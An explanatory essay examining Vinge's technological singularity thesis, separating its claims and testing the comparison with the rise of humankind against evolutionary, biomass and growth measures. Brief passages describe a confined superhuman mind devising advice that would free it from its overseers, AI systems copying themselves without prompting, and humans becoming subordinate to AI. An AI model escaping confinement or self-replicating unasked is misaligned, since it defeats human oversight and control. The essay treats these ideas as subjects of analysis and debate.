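# Superintelligence as a change comparable to the rise of humankind, and whether anyone can forecast past it

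## What Vinge claimed in 1993

Vernor Vinge used the phrase "technological singularity" for the arrival of superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every kind of thinking. He held that this arrival would change the world about as much as the rise of humankind did, and that people's existing models of the future would stop working at that point. Either claim could be right without the other.

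Vinge worked in the mathematics department of San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. Ray Kurzweil's *What is the Singularity?* lists the novels *A Fire Upon the Deep*, *A Deepness in the Sky* and *Rainbows End* among his Hugo Award winners. He had written about smarter minds since at least 1966, when the magazine *Analog* printed "Bookworm, Run!", a story whose hero is a chimpanzee that experimenters have raised to human intelligence.

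In March 1993, Vinge presented a short paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, at VISION-21, a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. In The Decoder's copy, the abstract begins with a forecast that people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The next sentence is "Shortly after, the human era will be ended."

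### The argument of the paper

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, starts from the acceleration of technology during the twentieth century and places his readers "on the edge of change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth". The cause he gives is the creation of entities with greater-than-human intelligence, and he names four ways in which it might come about:

- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
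- Large computer networks "wake up" together with the people who use them.
- The link between person and computer becomes so close that the user counts as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find means to improve the human intellect itself.

Vinge was more confident because there were several routes. That reasoning is weaker than it looks, because he also said that the first three of the four routes depend on better computer hardware, so a stall in hardware would set back all three. He expected the event within thirty years because hardware had been improving steadily, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

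Vinge thought intelligence amplification, his term for networks and interfaces together, was probably an easier route to superintelligence than stand-alone artificial intelligence, because the hardest development problems are already solved in human beings. He did not consider stand-alone AI the most likely route. He suggested allowing human-computer teams in chess tournaments, and he took early work on connecting nerves to silicon seriously. He had hoped amplification would also be safer, but he ended up unsure because the first amplified people would form "a rather sinister elite" with millions of years of competitive instinct behind them.

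Vinge argues that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, progress will be much faster and will include creating still more intelligent entities in even less time. He supports this with an analogy to how human thought outpaced natural selection.

Vinge allowed that superintelligence might never arrive. The philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose had argued against thinking machines, and nobody knew how much computing a brain does. At a workshop held by the company Thinking Machines in August 1992, most participants put hardware equal to a brain ten to forty years away. A minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more than people generally believed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. If that last group was right, Vinge wrote, hardware would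 level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed to improve it further. People would then have a golden age, but progress would end.

Vinge thought, however, that if the singularity can happen, it will. He argued that every advance in automation brings a military, economic or even artistic advantage, so a government that forbids an advance only ensures that somebody else gets it first. He doubted that built-in rules would help, because rules strict enough to work would leave a machine clearly less able than its unrestricted rivals. He considered the physical extinction of humankind a possible outcome.

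### Weak and strong superhumanity

The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines and examining their results before using them. Vinge answered with a thought experiment in which you are locked in your home, with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. A year of your thought takes about 32 seconds of their time, so in one of their afternoons you have more than four centuries to devise advice that would also set you free.

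Vinge uses "weak superhumanity" for a human-like mind that runs faster and "strong superhumanity" for a mind that is better in kind. He admits that it is hard to say what a strongly superhuman mind would be like, and he explains the difference with a dog. He imagines running a dog's mind at very high speed and asks whether a thousand years of dog life would "add up to any human insight". At a million-fold speed-up, the thousand years would pass in about nine hours, and the result would presumably still be a dog's mind, only with more experience. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), a longer text of the paper, adds that the result might be different if somebody cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up. Speed still matters, but its effect depends on the quality of thought already there.

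Vinge's claims about foresight depend largely on this distinction between weak and strong superhumanity. Given enough time, a person could in principle think of anything a weakly superhuman mind thinks of, and could check it afterwards. Vinge complained that many speculations about superintelligence assume this easier case, and he expected better guesses to come from thinking about the strong one. He pictured strongly superhuman minds that exchange thoughts far faster than speech and that copy and merge pieces of themselves, so that it becomes unclear where one self ends and the next begins. The dog example shows that there is at least one gap in quality that speed does not close. It does not settle whether there is another such gap above human beings, and Vinge had no direct evidence for one.

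### Humankind, not life

Vinge used the phrase "the rise of human life on Earth" to mean the appearance of human beings among the other animals, not the origin of life. In the 1993 paper he asks what happens a month or two after the event and answers that he has only analogies. The one he offers is the rise of humankind. He also writes that the new regime would differ from the human past as radically as people differ from "the lower animals".

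Twelve years later, in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) listed earlier changes that might be compared to the singularity: the printing press, agriculture, fire, the rise of humankind within the animal kingdom and the beginnings of all life on Earth. He noted that the rise of humankind was "perhaps" the closest analogy. He listed the beginnings of life separately, with a question mark and no such note.

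Comparing superintelligence to the rise of humankind is a more modest claim than comparing it to the origin of life. Humans came to dominate a planet already full of living things, and most of those, such as bacteria, beetles and grass, carried on as before. Testing Vinge's claim therefore means looking at what separated people from other apes and what people then did to the world, not at the chemistry of the first cells.

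### Where the word came from

Vinge traced the idea of a singularity in human affairs to an earlier use by the mathematician John von Neumann. In a 1958 tribute, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people know them could not continue. Vinge quotes the passage but notes that von Neumann appears to have had ordinary progress in mind. For Vinge, superhuman intellect is the essence of the singularity, and without it people would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

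In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called this runaway an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge thought that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequence. He wrote that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

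Vinge linked the word "singularity" to machine intelligence in a short opinion piece for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. According to *Technological singularity*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, he argued that once people create intelligences greater than their own, society will undergo a transition like "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole".

By 1993, Vinge thought, writers of "hard" science fiction like him had already run into the problem. They try to tell specific stories about what technology may do while staying consistent with known science. More and more of them, he wrote, felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place their most extreme inventions millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable in the near future. Even interplanetary empires, not just galactic ones, now seemed to belong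 to the beings who would come after humankind.

This testimony is about novelists, and it only weakly supports the claim about foresight. A novelist needs characters readers can follow, so a world too strange for fiction may still allow a rougher kind of forecast. Broderick (2012), himself a science-fiction writer, observes that the problem rarely stops his colleagues from writing, since they can at least tell stories about the approach to superintelligence.

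### Four claims that travel together

Vinge's readers tend to accept or reject the singularity whole. The 1993 paper in fact contains four claims:

- **Arrival**: people will create superintelligence.
- **Speed**: progress will become far faster once superintelligence drives it.
- **Scale**: superintelligence will change the world about as much as the rise of humankind did.
- **Unpredictability**: people cannot foresee what happens after it arrives. In the strong form nothing can be known. In the mild form, to which Vinge later gave more room, people can know less than they could about the results of past advances.

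The last three claims concern what follows if superintelligence arrives. Someone who thinks it never will can therefore accept all three, and a missed date is not evidence against them.

Some of these claims can also be true while others are false. Suppose a company builds a superintelligence, but everything it designs still has to go through physical tests as slow as today's. Medical trials take years, and power stations take a decade to build. The arrival claim would then be true, but the speed claim would be false. Over two thousand years, the machine's work may still remake the planet as thoroughly as people have, which would make the scale claim true. If the engineers also know what goal they gave it and that it will keep that goal, they can foresee the broad outcome, so strong unpredictability is false.

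If the company instead restricted the machine to pure mathematics, proofs would appear a thousand times faster than before and nobody could guess the next theorem, but life outside the journals would go on as usual. The claims about speed and unpredictability would hold, at least within mathematics, but the claim about scale would fail. Vinge's own "glut of technical riches" is the remaining case, in which progress is fast but no superhuman mind is behind it.

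In a September 1997 email, *Re: Black Goo*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom answered a correspondent who defined the singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless (Bostrom 1997). He wrote that on this definition, whether a singularity occurs depends on who is looking and when. If he found one meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence in the universe, there would be no singularity for him, even amid immensely accelerated change and an explosion of computing power.

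### Three attempts to sort them

A year later the economist Robin Hanson tried to have the idea examined properly. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) explains that conversations about the singularity ranged so widely that they seldom stayed on one point for long. He invited 34 people to comment, among them Good, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. For two weeks in September 1998 anyone could join the discussion on the mailing list of the Extropians, a circle of technological optimists. Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) later reprinted eight of the comments under the same title.

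Bostrom separated three things that an author might mean by "singularity". He called them Verticality (technological development becomes extremely fast), Superintelligence (somebody creates it) and Unpredictability (it is impossible to know what comes afterwards). Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell whether all three belonged to the definition. If the first two came true and the third failed, it was unclear whether there had been no singularity or one whose nature Vinge had mistaken. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, though one worth settling so that people would not talk past one another. He regretted that some had made Unpredictability the defining feature, because it tended to create a mental block. Vinge treated Verticality as a plausible side effect of superintelligence. He also remarked that earlier audiences had mostly balked at the idea of a machine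 equal to a human being, while this one mostly disputed his claim that superhumans would be unknowable.

Anders Sandberg, another of the thirteen, offered a different set of three. In the first, people become something more than human and beyond present understanding. The second is the inflexion point, where accelerating progress begins to slow, and the third is the prediction horizon, past which events become too strange to forecast. He thought the first was the most dangerous to reason with because so many discussions of it end with the claim that nobody can predict anything.

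Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, collects nine meanings of the term from the literature and notes that Vinge's essay mixes several of them. Some of the nine conflict. Some writers expect acceleration to continue and place the singularity somewhere up a steepening curve, while others place it at the inflexion point, where the curve begins to flatten. Sandberg sorts the nine into three main groups, which he credits to Bostrom: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence.

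Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of AI, also commented in 1998. Yudkowsky (2007) described three schools of thought, each with a cautious core claim and a strong one.

The Accelerating Change school holds that technological progress speeds up further progress, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong form claims that change follows smooth curves, which people can use to date future inventions fairly precisely. The Event Horizon school, which Yudkowsky attributes to Vinge, holds that minds better than human ones will make the future different in kind. Its strong form claims that only a mind at least as good could predict such a mind, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable. The Intelligence Explosion school, to which Good and Yudkowsky belong, holds that smarter minds can make still smarter minds. Its strong form claims that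 each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, until the process reaches superintelligence.

The core claims support one another, but the strong ones conflict. For example, someone might forecast the year 2099 by extending the historical trend in computer chips past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines. The strong Event Horizon claim implies that no such forecast is possible. The strong Intelligence Explosion claim implies that the forecast is possible but wrong, because progress will have outpaced the old trend. These two strong claims also conflict with each other, because forecasting a surge that continues up to superintelligence means predicting what happens after the first smarter-than-human mind.

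The three schemes line up with Vinge's four claims roughly as follows.

| Claim | Bostrom | Sandberg | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Superintelligence | Emergence of superintelligence | Assumed by Event Horizon and Intelligence Explosion |
| Speed | Verticality | Accelerating change, intelligence explosion | Accelerating Change, Intelligence Explosion |
| Scale | No separate name | Phase transition, a shift to new forms of organisation | Core claim of Event Horizon |
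| Unpredictability | Unpredictability | Prediction horizon | Strong claim of Event Horizon |

Bostrom and Yudkowsky capture Vinge's claim about scale less well than his other claims. Bostrom has no category for it, and Yudkowsky groups it with unpredictability, although an enormous change can still be predictable.

### Why not "horizon"?

Much of the confusion about the singularity comes from the word itself. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains that a singularity is the point where a mathematical function breaks down, usually because it has "shot off toward infinity", and that the function here is the rate of progress. On that reading the singularity looks physically impossible, and Sandberg reports that critics have dismissed it for that reason.

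In his 2005 talk, Vinge described a singularity in mathematics as a place where some regularity is lost, and "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". The absolute value function, |x|, is a simple example. Its graph is a V, with a slope that jumps from −1 to +1 at the bottom. The rule that gave the slope everywhere to the left fails at that point, though the function's value there is zero. Vinge took from physics the idea of a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is less predictable than what came before.

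Several people in the 1998 discussion preferred the word "horizon", which would have avoided the trouble with infinity. A horizon recedes as a traveller advances, so the word suggests that people could move along with events and always see some way ahead. In a message that Hanson passed on to the list (*Singularity*, 1998), Vinge conceded that somebody who became greater than human would more properly regard the event as a horizon. But he objected that the word assumes the person who arrives is the same one who set out. A child might be called an enhanced four-cell embryo, but the change is too great to compare to a traveller's journey. He had the same doubt when he imagined computer systems in which single processes had the power of a human mind.

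He also thought "horizon" made the event sound too much like earlier advances in technology, which the human mind had been flexible enough to adjust to. He expected this change to be about as large as the difference between a human and a chimpanzee or, he joked, a goldfish.

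## What it would mean for a change to match the rise of humankind

Vinge compared superintelligence to the rise of humankind without saying how to measure the size of either change. Size could mean the speed of problem-solving, the way information passes between generations, the rate of growth, or how much of the planet is rearranged. These measures often disagree, so nobody can test the comparison without first choosing among them.

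### The argument from speed of adaptation

Vinge's own measure is speed. In the 1993 paper, Vinge gives the argument in a few sentences, which amount to four steps:

1. Animals adapt to problems and make inventions, but often no faster than natural selection works. The world itself does the testing.
2. People carry a model of the world in their heads and can ask "what if?", so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection.
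3. Superhuman machines would run such simulations at much higher speeds again.
4. Life after that would therefore differ from the human past as radically as people differ from the lower animals.

If winters turn colder, a herd of deer adapts because the animals with thin coats die or leave fewer young, and after perhaps a hundred generations the herd has thicker fur. A person who feels the cold can instead imagine a night without a coat and a night under a bearskin, and start sewing. Vinge does not show where "thousands of times" comes from, but the figure is easy to defend in a case like this. A hundred generations of deer take several centuries and a coat takes a few days, so the ratio is in the tens of thousands. Whether clever individuals or accumulated culture contributed more to human history is a separate dispute, because Step 2 depends only on the two together being faster than selection.

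Step 3 is weaker than it looks. When people began to think ahead, testing moved from the world into a model and became much faster. The machines in step 3 change only the speed, which makes them only weakly superhuman in Vinge's terms. To match the rise of humankind on speed alone, they would have to beat people by about as much as people beat natural selection. They would also have to beat all of humankind, including its universities and companies, not just one person.

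Thinking is only part of solving a problem. If a ten-year engineering project consists of nine years of thought and one year of physical tests, a machine that thinks infinitely fast still needs the year of tests, so it finishes the project only ten times faster. To finish a thousand times faster, it would have to complete the tests in less than four days, which would require simulating most of them. The case for such a speedup is therefore strongest in fields like software, where simulation can replace physical tests, and weakest where nobody has a good enough model, as with the effects of a new drug over twenty years.

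Vinge also wrote that developments people had expected in "a million years", if ever, would probably happen in the next century, which is about ten thousand times faster. The human species appeared about 300,000 years ago, according to *Environmental changes and the emergence of zoonoses*, so at that rate a change as large as everything people have done since would take thirty years. This makes the claim about scale specific enough to be proved false. If the world still looked broadly familiar a century after superintelligence arrived, that would be strong evidence against the claim.

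*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) considers AI systems whose parts and learning rules undergo Darwinian evolution. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary by the researchers' institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that such systems could inherit traits their predecessors acquired and improve by design instead of waiting for useful mutations. People already pass on and deliberately improve their knowledge, but they cannot do either with their brains, so a child of two mathematicians still has to learn to count. If machines could redesign the system that does their thinking and pass it on, step 3 would describe a new way of adapting as well as a faster one.

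### New ways of passing on information

In 1995, the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed eight major transitions in evolution. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* explains that they mainly had in mind changes in how "information is stored and transmitted", such as the joining of separate genes into chromosomes. The last transition on their list is from primate societies to human societies with language, so the rise of humankind counts as a major transition by this measure.

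AI may also qualify, even if it is not superintelligent. A surgeon needs years to teach a student, while engineers can copy a trained AI system with its skills. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, likens the retraining of today's large language models to Lamarckian inheritance, in which offspring inherit what their parents acquired during life. If that is enough to qualify, the information measure is easy to satisfy, and satisfying it is weak evidence that a change is as large as the rise of humankind.

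Maynard Smith and Szathmáry also described a stricter feature of transitions, which is that some entities that could replicate on their own beforehand can afterwards replicate only as parts of a larger unit. For example, an ancient bacterium that moved into another microbe became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy and can no longer live outside it. Critics pointed out that language does not meet this standard, because people who use language still reproduce as separate organisms. Much of the field has since focused on transitions in individuality, in which new units appear for natural selection to act on.

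By that standard, the rise of humankind is probably not a major transition at all. But *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes a proposal by Andersson and Czárán that a closed group of early humans, together with its own culture, formed a kind of proto-organism more than 500,000 years ago. *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition* (2025) argues for a looser framework that covers new levels of organisation in general, not only new individuals.

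The stricter standard has nevertheless produced the most detailed recent comparison between AI and the great changes in the history of life. Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, argue that as people and AI come to depend on each other, selection could begin to act on the pair as a unit. In the 2026 paper, Rainey sets out three routes:

- AI systems persist and shape human lives but do not reproduce. They change which people do well, without forming a new individual.
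- AI systems reproduce and evolve as lineages of their own, and then enter a partnership with people, much as two microbes once did.
- Children inherit AI systems from their parents. Institutions might ensure that each child receives a system derived from the ones its parents used, so that the human and the AI pass down the generations together.

Rainey calls all of this speculative, but he uses the history of the mitochondrion to warn that people could end up subordinate to AI. The mitochondrion was once a bacterium that partnered with an archaeon. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus and took over regulating the cell, while the bacterium lost most of its genes. Nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees that the lineage that starts a transition ends up in control.

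None of this requires superintelligence. Under the inheritance route, ordinary software would be enough if the rule for handing it down were sufficiently firm. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, adds that even if a human–AI pair became an evolutionary individual, it would need further organisation to count as a single mind. Müller and colleagues make a related point about danger with the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates its mammalian hosts without any intelligence. Szathmáry has warned of a new major transition in which evolvable AI replaces or at least dominates people. The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied that Müller and colleagues had overstated how close this is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, though they concede that evolution did not produce this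 behaviour. This dispute is about timing and has little bearing on how large such a transition would be.

### What people have done to the planet

Physical dominance is easier to measure. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, estimated the carbon mass of all the main groups of living things, so that differences in water content would not distort the result. Their figures, as reprinted in *Statistics to open your eyes* (2019), are about 0.06 billion tonnes for people, 0.1 billion for livestock and 0.007 billion for wild mammals. People and their livestock therefore make up about 96% of the mass of the world's mammals.

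The mass of human-made objects has grown even faster. Emily Elhacham and colleagues estimated in 2020 that buildings, roads, machines and other products weighed about 1.1 trillion tonnes, roughly as much as all living things without their water. At the start of the twentieth century, human-made objects weighed about 3% as much as living things.

People also move more than other land animals do. Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues (2025), in *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined*, multiplied the mass of each group of animals by the distance it travels in a year. The human total is over 40 times their best estimate for all wild land mammals, birds and arthropods together, and human walking alone probably exceeds that estimate.

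Most of this happened very late, after the start of agriculture. Our World in Data puts the mass of land mammals at about 120 million tonnes 100,000 years ago, nearly all of it wild, and at 90 million tonnes 10,000 years ago. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates that in the 1850s wild mammals, including those in the sea, still weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as people and domesticated mammals together. According to the Weizmann Institute, people and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, while wild mammals have fallen to about 60 million.

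The older figures, which estimate animal numbers before humans, are uncertain. Bar-On and colleagues pointed this out themselves, but *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* argues that journalists and campaigners have largely ignored it. The comparison with 1850 does not depend on the older figures.

Comparing superintelligence to the rise of humankind is ambiguous, because "the rise of humankind" can mean the appearance of a new kind of mind or everything that followed. Human beings had little physical effect for most of their existence. Someone who weighed the world's mammals 100,000 years ago would have seen no great change, although humans had already existed for some 200,000 years. Vinge's analogy for the first month or two after superintelligence fits the first meaning, while his talk of a million years' developments in a century fits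 the second. A superintelligence might match the appearance of the human mind and still take a long time to match the effects that followed.

Human dominance has limits. Wild land animals, including insects, still weigh about ten times as much as people. Marine animals move more than seven times as much mass as people do, even after industrial fishing and whaling cut that movement by more than half. Bacteria and similar microbes weigh about 200 billion tonnes, nearly 500 times as much as people. When the physicist Michael Nielsen raised bacteria in the 1998 discussion, Vinge conceded that they "really are undominated" and that people and superhumans might live in the same area. He also speculated that superhumans might prefer to live elsewhere, such as on the surface of a neutron star. In that case, the change could be enormous and still leave most of the Earth's surface as it was.

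### Agriculture and industry as yardsticks

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, used a different comparison. He defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition does not require superintelligence, because many merely competent machines could meet it by doing most of the world's work.

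Karnofsky's bar sounds lower than Vinge's, since humans carried out the agricultural and industrial revolutions after our species had arisen. It is lower in terms of the speed of adaptation, because farmers and factory owners solved problems with the same kind of brain as hunters, even if they had better tools and more neighbours to learn from.

Comparing growth rates gives almost the opposite result. If the human species had begun with just two people, an unrealistically low number, it would have needed 29 doublings to reach one billion. Over 300,000 years, that is about ten thousand years per doubling. A larger starting population would make the average doubling slower. The population then grew from one billion to eight billion in about two centuries, which is three doublings of around seventy years each. Population growth in the industrial age was therefore about 150 times faster than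 the earlier average. Robin Hanson's model of growth modes describes world output as going through a series of similar jumps in growth rate.

Another jump of the same size would cut the doubling time to about half a year. No human population could grow that fast, but a population of machines might. Measured by economic growth, Karnofsky's comparison is the harder one to match, because the appearance of human beings by itself barely affected it. Anyone who uses economic growth to judge whether superintelligence has matched the rise of humankind is comparing it to the last few thousand years, and mostly to the last two hundred.

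### Where the measures disagree

Printing, nuclear weapons and an obedient superintelligence are useful test cases because people disagree about how large a change each is or would be. The table lists rough verdicts, with a separate column for the stricter biological standard.

| Change | Faster adaptation | New way to pass on information | New evolutionary individual | Jump in growth | Physical dominance |
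|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance of human beings | Yes | Yes, with language | Disputed | Very little at first | Very little at first |
| Agriculture | Slightly | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Industry | Slightly | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Printing | Slightly | Partly | No | Not directly | No |
| Nuclear weapons | No | No | No | No | Destruction only |
| Superintelligence as a tool | Yes | Probably | No | If people use it widely | If people use it widely |

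A definition of "comparable to the rise of humankind" that included printing would be too loose to be interesting, though Vinge put printing on his 2005 list of possible comparisons. Printing made copies of writing far cheaper and let readers build on the work of strangers in other countries. But writing had already stored the information, readers thought no faster than before, and the great jump in growth came about three centuries later.

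Nuclear weapons expose a problem with using physical dominance as the measure. A large enough nuclear war could change the total mass of the world's mammals within days, and so could an asteroid. Neither would be like the rise of humankind, because nobody could use the blast to turn a forest into wheat fields and keep them that way for a thousand years. Dominance should therefore count only changes that somebody can aim and sustain, which means that even a catastrophe that wiped out humankind could fall far short of Vinge's comparison.

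An obedient superintelligence is the hardest case. A government might own a machine that answers any technical question within a minute and does nothing else. Vinge denied that such a machine would remain a tool, but if he was wrong, it would pass the test of adaptation speed as long as people acted on its answers quickly. It would fail the stricter biological standard because it would persist without reproducing, as in the first of Rainey's routes. Growth and dominance would depend on its owners. If they used it to rebuild every city and farm, the physical record would look much the same as if the machine had done so for its own purposes.

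So a change could match the rise of humankind in adaptation speed, growth and physical dominance while people stayed in charge. Control is a large part of what Vinge meant when he wrote that the human era would end, and those three measures do not show who has it.

Rainey thinks the line between tool and partner could also shift without anyone noticing, and gives companies as an example. Companies vary and compete, but they do not ordinarily reproduce. If a company stored its routines, training and decision rules in an AI system that started out as office software, somebody could copy that system to a new site, where it would recruit staff and produce a similar company. Market competition would then favour the combinations of company and AI that copy themselves most reliably, and would keep the employees who comply with them.

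Adaptation speed is the measure closest to what Vinge argued, and it distinguishes the appearance of human beings from printing and the bomb. It is also the hardest to observe, because nobody keeps statistics on how fast a civilisation solves its problems. Growth and mass are easy to observe but can lag far behind adaptation speed, as they did for human beings. A year of normal growth after superintelligence arrived would therefore not refute the scale claim, though a century of normal growth would be hard to reconcile with it.

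### Arguing from one past case

The rise of humankind happened only once, and nobody can work out from a single case how the size of a change depends on the size of the improvement in thinking that preceded it. Perhaps any large improvement in thinking remakes the planet, or perhaps only the step from almost no foresight to some foresight does.

Travel shows how a second improvement can matter less than the first. Ocean-going ships connected continents whose peoples had been apart for thousands of years. Jet aircraft cross the Atlantic about a hundred times faster than Columbus did, but they have changed the world much less than his ships because the continents were already in contact. Similarly, machines that think faster might change the world less than the rise of humankind did. The comparison is also not independent evidence for Vinge's expectation, because he chose the rise of humankind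 for its resemblance to what he expected from superintelligence.

Vinge partly admitted this. In 1993 he conceded that he had only analogies, and in his 1998 replies he described the singularity as one scenario among several, though one of the more likely ones.

The best reply is to claim less from the analogy, since one case is enough to show that something is possible. Humans, a new kind of problem-solver made of the same materials as other apes and subject to the same physics, came to outweigh the world's wild mammals many times over. Anyone who says that no change in thinking ability could have effects on that scale has to explain why it happened before. The argument for a second such change then has to rest on the mechanism: how much faster machines would solve problems, how many problems can be solved by simulation, and how soon the solutions can be put into practice. People can study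 each of these without a second historical example.

This reply defends the scale claim as a serious possibility but does not show that it is probable. It also assumes that better problem-solving is what made humankind different.

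## Whether intelligence explains the human rise and would speed progress again

Humans and chimpanzees share an ancestor that lived roughly six or seven million years ago. The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts and layout, yet humans have walked on the Moon while chimpanzees use stones to crack nuts. Anyone who concludes that better minds would transform the world again assumes that the difference in brains caused the difference in power. Anyone who concludes that progress would also speed up again assumes that better minds would make still better ones.

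### The step from ape to human

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, uses human evolution to judge how hard it is to improve a mind. *Homo erectus* appeared about two million years after the first *Australopithecus*, an upright ape with a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's, and *Homo sapiens* followed in rather less than another two million. If each improvement were much harder than the one before, natural selection should have needed far longer for the second step than for the first. Yudkowsky infers that modest amounts of extra selection kept producing large practical gains.

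He adds that people have never been able to use the gains from their discoveries to improve their own brains, while a machine could buy more processors or rewrite its own software. If he is right, its progress should be much faster than humankind's.

Yudkowsky himself calls the comparison of intervals "incredibly oversimplified". Years are a poor measure of how strongly selection was acting. The timing of the gains is a bigger problem, because people with brains of roughly modern size had little physical effect on the planet until they took up farming. A large brain may have been necessary for cities and steam engines, but it cannot explain their timing.

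In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich instead attributes the human rise mainly to know-how that people inherit from earlier generations and that no individual could work out alone. One of his examples is the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people ate nardoo, a fern that is harmful unless prepared correctly. Burke and Wills were of normal intelligence, but they adopted the food without learning the whole procedure and wasted away while eating it.

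François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, applied the same idea to machines in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions. No person has designed a mind more intelligent than their own. Civilisation improves itself, but gradually and through the work of billions of people, and Chollet expected machines to join that process rather than break away from it.

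A 2007 experiment gives the cultural account some support. Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to about a hundred chimpanzees and about a hundred children aged two and a half. The two groups did about equally well on problems about space, quantity and cause and effect, but the children were far better at learning from what someone showed them.

But that advantage is a feature of the children's brains. Chimpanzees raised in human homes picked up very little human culture. The best known, Washoe, learned more than a hundred signs, fewer than the number of words most two-year-olds know. The two causes seem to multiply each other, since accumulated knowledge is useless to a brain that cannot learn from others, and a person without that knowledge can starve next to edible food. In his 1998 comments, Robin Hanson said the decisive step was general language, which let inventions spread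 quickly. If he was right, the human rise came from crossing a threshold that can be crossed only once.

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano, who works on AI safety, questioned whether the human rise implies a similar jump in AI. He accepted that small changes to the brain might have produced an enormous gain. But natural selection favoured chimpanzees that fed, fought and mated well, and barely selected for skill at inventing technology. Simple changes that would have made apes much better at technology could therefore go unused for millions of years. Similarly, if a breeder who has always selected horses for racing starts selecting them for ploughing, the first few generations will improve quickly, but those gains are a poor guide to how horses improve after a century of selection for ploughing. AI companies have tried to build useful machines from the start, so Christiano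 expected them to adopt such changes as they became feasible, with no single jump.

His reply weakens the case for a sudden change but leaves open how large the change would eventually be. The reply also depends on companies knowing what to select for. Developers train language models largely to predict text, then adapt them to useful work, so they could still overlook a simple change that matters greatly for research.

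### What this implies for machines that copy and share

These accounts lead to different expectations about machines that can copy themselves and pool what they learn. If brainpower explains most of the human rise, a machine with a mind only modestly better than a human's could be far more capable, even working alone. Copying it would multiply that advantage.

If culture explains most of the human rise, one brilliant machine working alone would achieve little, but a million ordinary ones that shared their discoveries might achieve a great deal. Engineers can copy a trained system along with its skills, so whatever one machine learned could reach the others the same day. The cultural account, which critics often use against Vinge, supports his claim about the scale of the change if machines turn out to be better than people at sharing and building on knowledge. But it implies a more gradual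 change, spread over many machines. Today's language models have already absorbed much of the knowledge in human writing, so further gains depend on what machines discover themselves, and many discoveries need slow physical tests.

Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated both points on the Extropians' mailing list. John Clark argued that an AI could pass on every acquired improvement, so its evolution would be very fast. Hanson replied that this was a reason to expect faster change, all else being equal, but not any particular speed. Damien Sullivan thought that superintelligences already existed in the form of companies, since a company can build a Boeing 747 even though no single person fully understands one. He expected directly linked minds to make such organisations more efficient without fundamentally changing how they work.

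Christiano's view is the easiest to check early, because it implies that people will see machines double the pace of some research before they see a hundredfold increase.

### When gains produce further gains

Suppose an AI system improves itself by ten points on some scale, and each gain allows another that is a fixed multiple of its size. If the multiple is 0.8, the gains are 10, 8, 6.4, 5.1, 4.1 and so on, and their total never reaches 50. If it is 1.2, the gains are 10, 12, 14.4, 17.3, 20.7 and so on, and they keep growing.

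| Total gain after | Ratio 0.8 | Ratio 1.0 | Ratio 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 rounds | 24 | 30 | 36 |
| 5 rounds | 34 | 50 | 74 |
| 10 rounds | 45 | 100 | 260 |
| 20 rounds | 49 | 200 | 1,867 |

A machine that can improve itself will therefore cause an intelligence explosion only if each gain leads to another at least as large.

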